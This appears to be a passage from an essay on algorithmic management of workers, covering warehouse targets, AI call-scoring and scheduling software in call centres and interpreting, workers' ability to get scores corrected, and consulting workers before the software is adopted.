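The higher the target, the further each uncorrected fault sets a worker back. The warehouse workers wrote online that a new picker has to handle over 200 items an hour, and about 420 in peak season. A picker who waits five minutes for a replacement scanner falls about 17 items behind at 200 an hour and 35 behind at 420. Bianet's *Çağrı merkezleri* quotes a hospital call handler in Turkey who has two and a half minutes per patient and sees warnings on her screen to shorten her calls. Her union says that targets rise every year and that people who miss them risk losing their jobs.

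Workload can also grow because nobody corrects a forecast. Truthout's *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* describes LanguageLine, an American telephone interpreting company that introduced AI scheduling software in 2025. Sara Ramirez, a Spanish interpreter, used to email or phone her supervisor about problems. After the change, her break moved around, whole shifts disappeared at short notice, and in busy hours she had as little as 15 seconds between calls instead of a few minutes. The company blamed the erratic schedules mainly on federal budget cuts and an immigration crackdown that affected its clients, and said it had since adjusted the system.

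Both explanations could be partly true, and a wrong forecast can produce data that seem to confirm it. If interpreters fear for their performance scores and take the next call after 15 seconds, the data will seem to show that 15 seconds is enough. To find out whether it was, a manager would have to ask them how they coped. The union that wants to represent these interpreters surveyed 161 of them, and most reported high levels of burnout, though people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

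### Call centres with and without correction

A study of British call centres comes closest to separating the effects of the software from the effects of the missing correction. Elisa Pannini and Chiara Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives in eight call centres, and described the results in Social Europe in October 2026. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of the agents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis, software that judges the emotional tone of a conversation. The software now scores every call, whereas supervisors used to listen to a sample.

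According to the union representatives, sentiment measures can affect up to 40% of an agent's variable pay. Some workers saw their scores drop without explanation after the software was introduced. Developers and managers assured them that it analyses only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that it also responds to tone, or penalises certain accents and neurodiverse employees. Nobody gave the agents clear criteria, so they couldn't confirm this suspicion or work out how to improve.

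In some of the call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a call with a poor score, while in others this is hard to arrange. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where scores were easier to challenge and a manager could correct them. Both groups work under similar software, so the difference suggests that being able to get scores corrected affects how workers feel, separately from the monitoring itself.

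Pannini and Benassi's finding does not prove that correction caused the better feelings, and they do not report how large the difference is. A call centre that lets agents challenge scores may also have a stronger union, higher pay or kinder managers, any of which might make workers resent the software less. Agents who already trust their manager are also more likely to believe that a challenge would succeed. A better test would follow several call centres that introduce the same right to a review at different times, and compare pay, resignations and corrected scores before and after, much as Hoffman and colleagues did with the hiring test.

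The survey also measures feelings. Those feelings, and the trust that Schauer and colleagues measured, could improve even if managers corrected few errors. Finding out whether agents get their money back would require knowing how many scores the managers changed.

Other research on call centres supports the link between correction and control. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes two groups of call-centre workers who both noticed wrong advice from AI. Those allowed to follow their own judgement felt more autonomy and more control over the quality of their service. Agents could also take or ignore a suggestion when scores were used for coaching, because they knew what had happened on the call. Much of that context disappeared when employers used the same scores in performance evaluations, which made the result partly arbitrary.

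An employer can honestly say that its software makes no decisions and still expose its staff to unchecked approval. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) reports that the British firm's system assesses over 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a pass or fail, which they use to evaluate performance. Many of the callers have recently lost a relative. The company says the tool only supports staff and does not make decisions. But a manager who sees a fail and does not listen to the call has no other basis for judging it.

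#### Appeals to the person who approved

An agent's appeal often goes back to the manager who accepted the score, and he has to admit a mistake to grant it. But he can listen to the recording of the six-minute call and decide for himself whether the agent was rude. The picker's manager has no recording of her 40 minutes. By the time she appeals, her colleague may have forgotten lending her a battery, and her manager may look again at the same scan record and reach the same answer.

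The recording helps less if the scoring software is at fault. A manager can hear that a call went well and raise its score, but if the software marks down a Glaswegian accent, it will do so again on the next call, and the agent would have to appeal every time. Somebody above the manager has to change the software, and the manager can't report a problem he doesn't know about. Many managers in the British call centres had only a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked.

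### Workers who prefer the software

Software can also improve working life. Suppose one in ten of an agent's calls goes badly. A supervisor who listens to five calls chosen at random will hear at least two bad ones about 8% of the time, and may mistake a good agent for a poor one. Software that scores all 400 of her calls is much less likely to misjudge her through bad luck. But if her accent affects the scores, the software repeats the same error on every call, and averaging the scores doesn't reduce it.

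UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in a retail distribution warehouse, run by researchers from two American universities and the Chinese company Alibaba. Workers who believed an algorithm had set their workload were on average 17.9% more productive than those who believed a manager had. Because the comparison was between beliefs about who was in charge, it suggests that people may accept the same order more readily from a machine. Higher output does not show that the workers were happier, and the experiment did not examine what happens when the algorithm is wrong.

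*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) summarises research with mixed results. In some studies, people thought evaluation by AI was less respectful or empathetic. In others, productivity rose when workers valued the AI's consistency and impartiality, particularly if they expected a human manager to treat them unfairly. A worker whose supervisor gives the easy shifts to friends has good reason to prefer software. The paper's own finding, that AI-managed workers tolerate lower pay without losing motivation, is less comforting because an employer could use that tolerance to pay people less.

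These benefits come from software that treats everyone alike, and a manager who can correct it can bring the favouritism back. In the earlier example, a manager who cancelled warnings only for his friends would have taken away the one advantage the system gave his other staff. Employees therefore also have an interest in limits on correction, such as a rule that managers must cite a checkable fact for every override.

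The advantage also disappears if the errors affect some people more than others. A timer that applies the same rule to everyone still does more harm to pickers in the aisle with the bad connection.

### What employees know that their manager does not

To control a recommendation, a manager has to know the facts of the case, what the output means, and usually where the system goes wrong. Employees know the facts best, and can help most if the manager asks them before deciding.

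Employees are less able to say what the output means, because employers often do not tell them. According to the Communication Workers Union's *T&FS*, a 2024 survey of the union's British members in telecoms and financial services found that 87% did not know what data their employer collected about them, and 95% had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked. The union campaigns on this subject, and its members may differ from other workers. Still, a call-centre agent who doesn't know that talking over customers lowers her score can't point out that the line had a two-second delay.

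Finding out where the system goes wrong takes more than one case. An agent with a low score cannot tell whether her accent is the reason. A union representative who collected the scores of 50 agents could compare agents with and without the accent and show managers a pattern that none of them would see in individual reviews. To do this, representatives need access to the scores and criteria, and sometimes an expert to interpret them.

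Strong representation can produce that access, but does not always. Wood reviews case studies in which German works councils significantly influenced algorithmic management, and notes other research showing that low union membership and limited bargaining can weaken workers' position. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* compares how worker representatives at two similar telecoms companies, one in Germany and one in Norway, responded to algorithmic management in contact centres. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, describes a German logistics case in which management had not set out to build a surveillance system, but the software still concentrated knowledge at the top and left workers with less power.

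#### Consultation before the contract

Anyone who had done the job could have foreseen many of the mistakes in this reference. Pickers could have told the designers that scanners fail, and Social Europe's article on bargaining argues that workers generally know where the bottlenecks and hazards in their jobs are. But employers often consult workers too late. In many of the British call centres, managers consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the AI. By then the company may have signed a contract that fixes which data the software collects, so that adding a link to the fault log is more expensive than it would have been in the original specification.

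Consulting managers about the software is also no substitute for consulting the workers it will score. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* notes that 63% of the firms in the OECD's employer survey said they consult workers, but that these consultations mainly involve managers. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, also cites evidence from Nordic countries that the harm is smaller where workers have real influence over company decisions.

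Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, reports an experiment on consultation that the OECD ran with workers in three German manufacturing firms. The researchers simulated an algorithmic management system and varied it in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the technology should operate and agreed on a design that they thought preserved the firm's productivity gains and improved the jobs.

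The result shows that agreement is possible, although employers and unions often argue as though every improvement for workers reduced output. But it rests on the participants' judgement of a simulation, and a design that looked good to everyone in the laboratory might still produce wrong warnings on a busy night shift. German works councils also have a legal right to a say over technology that monitors employees, so managers there have to reach an agreement anyway. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The OECD's *AI and work*, which covers manufacturing and finance in seven countries, likewise associates consultation and training with better outcomes for workers, though employers who consult may also treat their staff better in other ways.

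Consultation before adoption covers the system as it is at that point, but vendors and head offices change their systems later. The bargaining article in Social Europe therefore proposes negotiations over substantial modifications too. In the call centres where scores fell without explanation, a representative who knew the criteria and when they changed could have checked whether the agents' work had got worse or the software had started scoring it differently.
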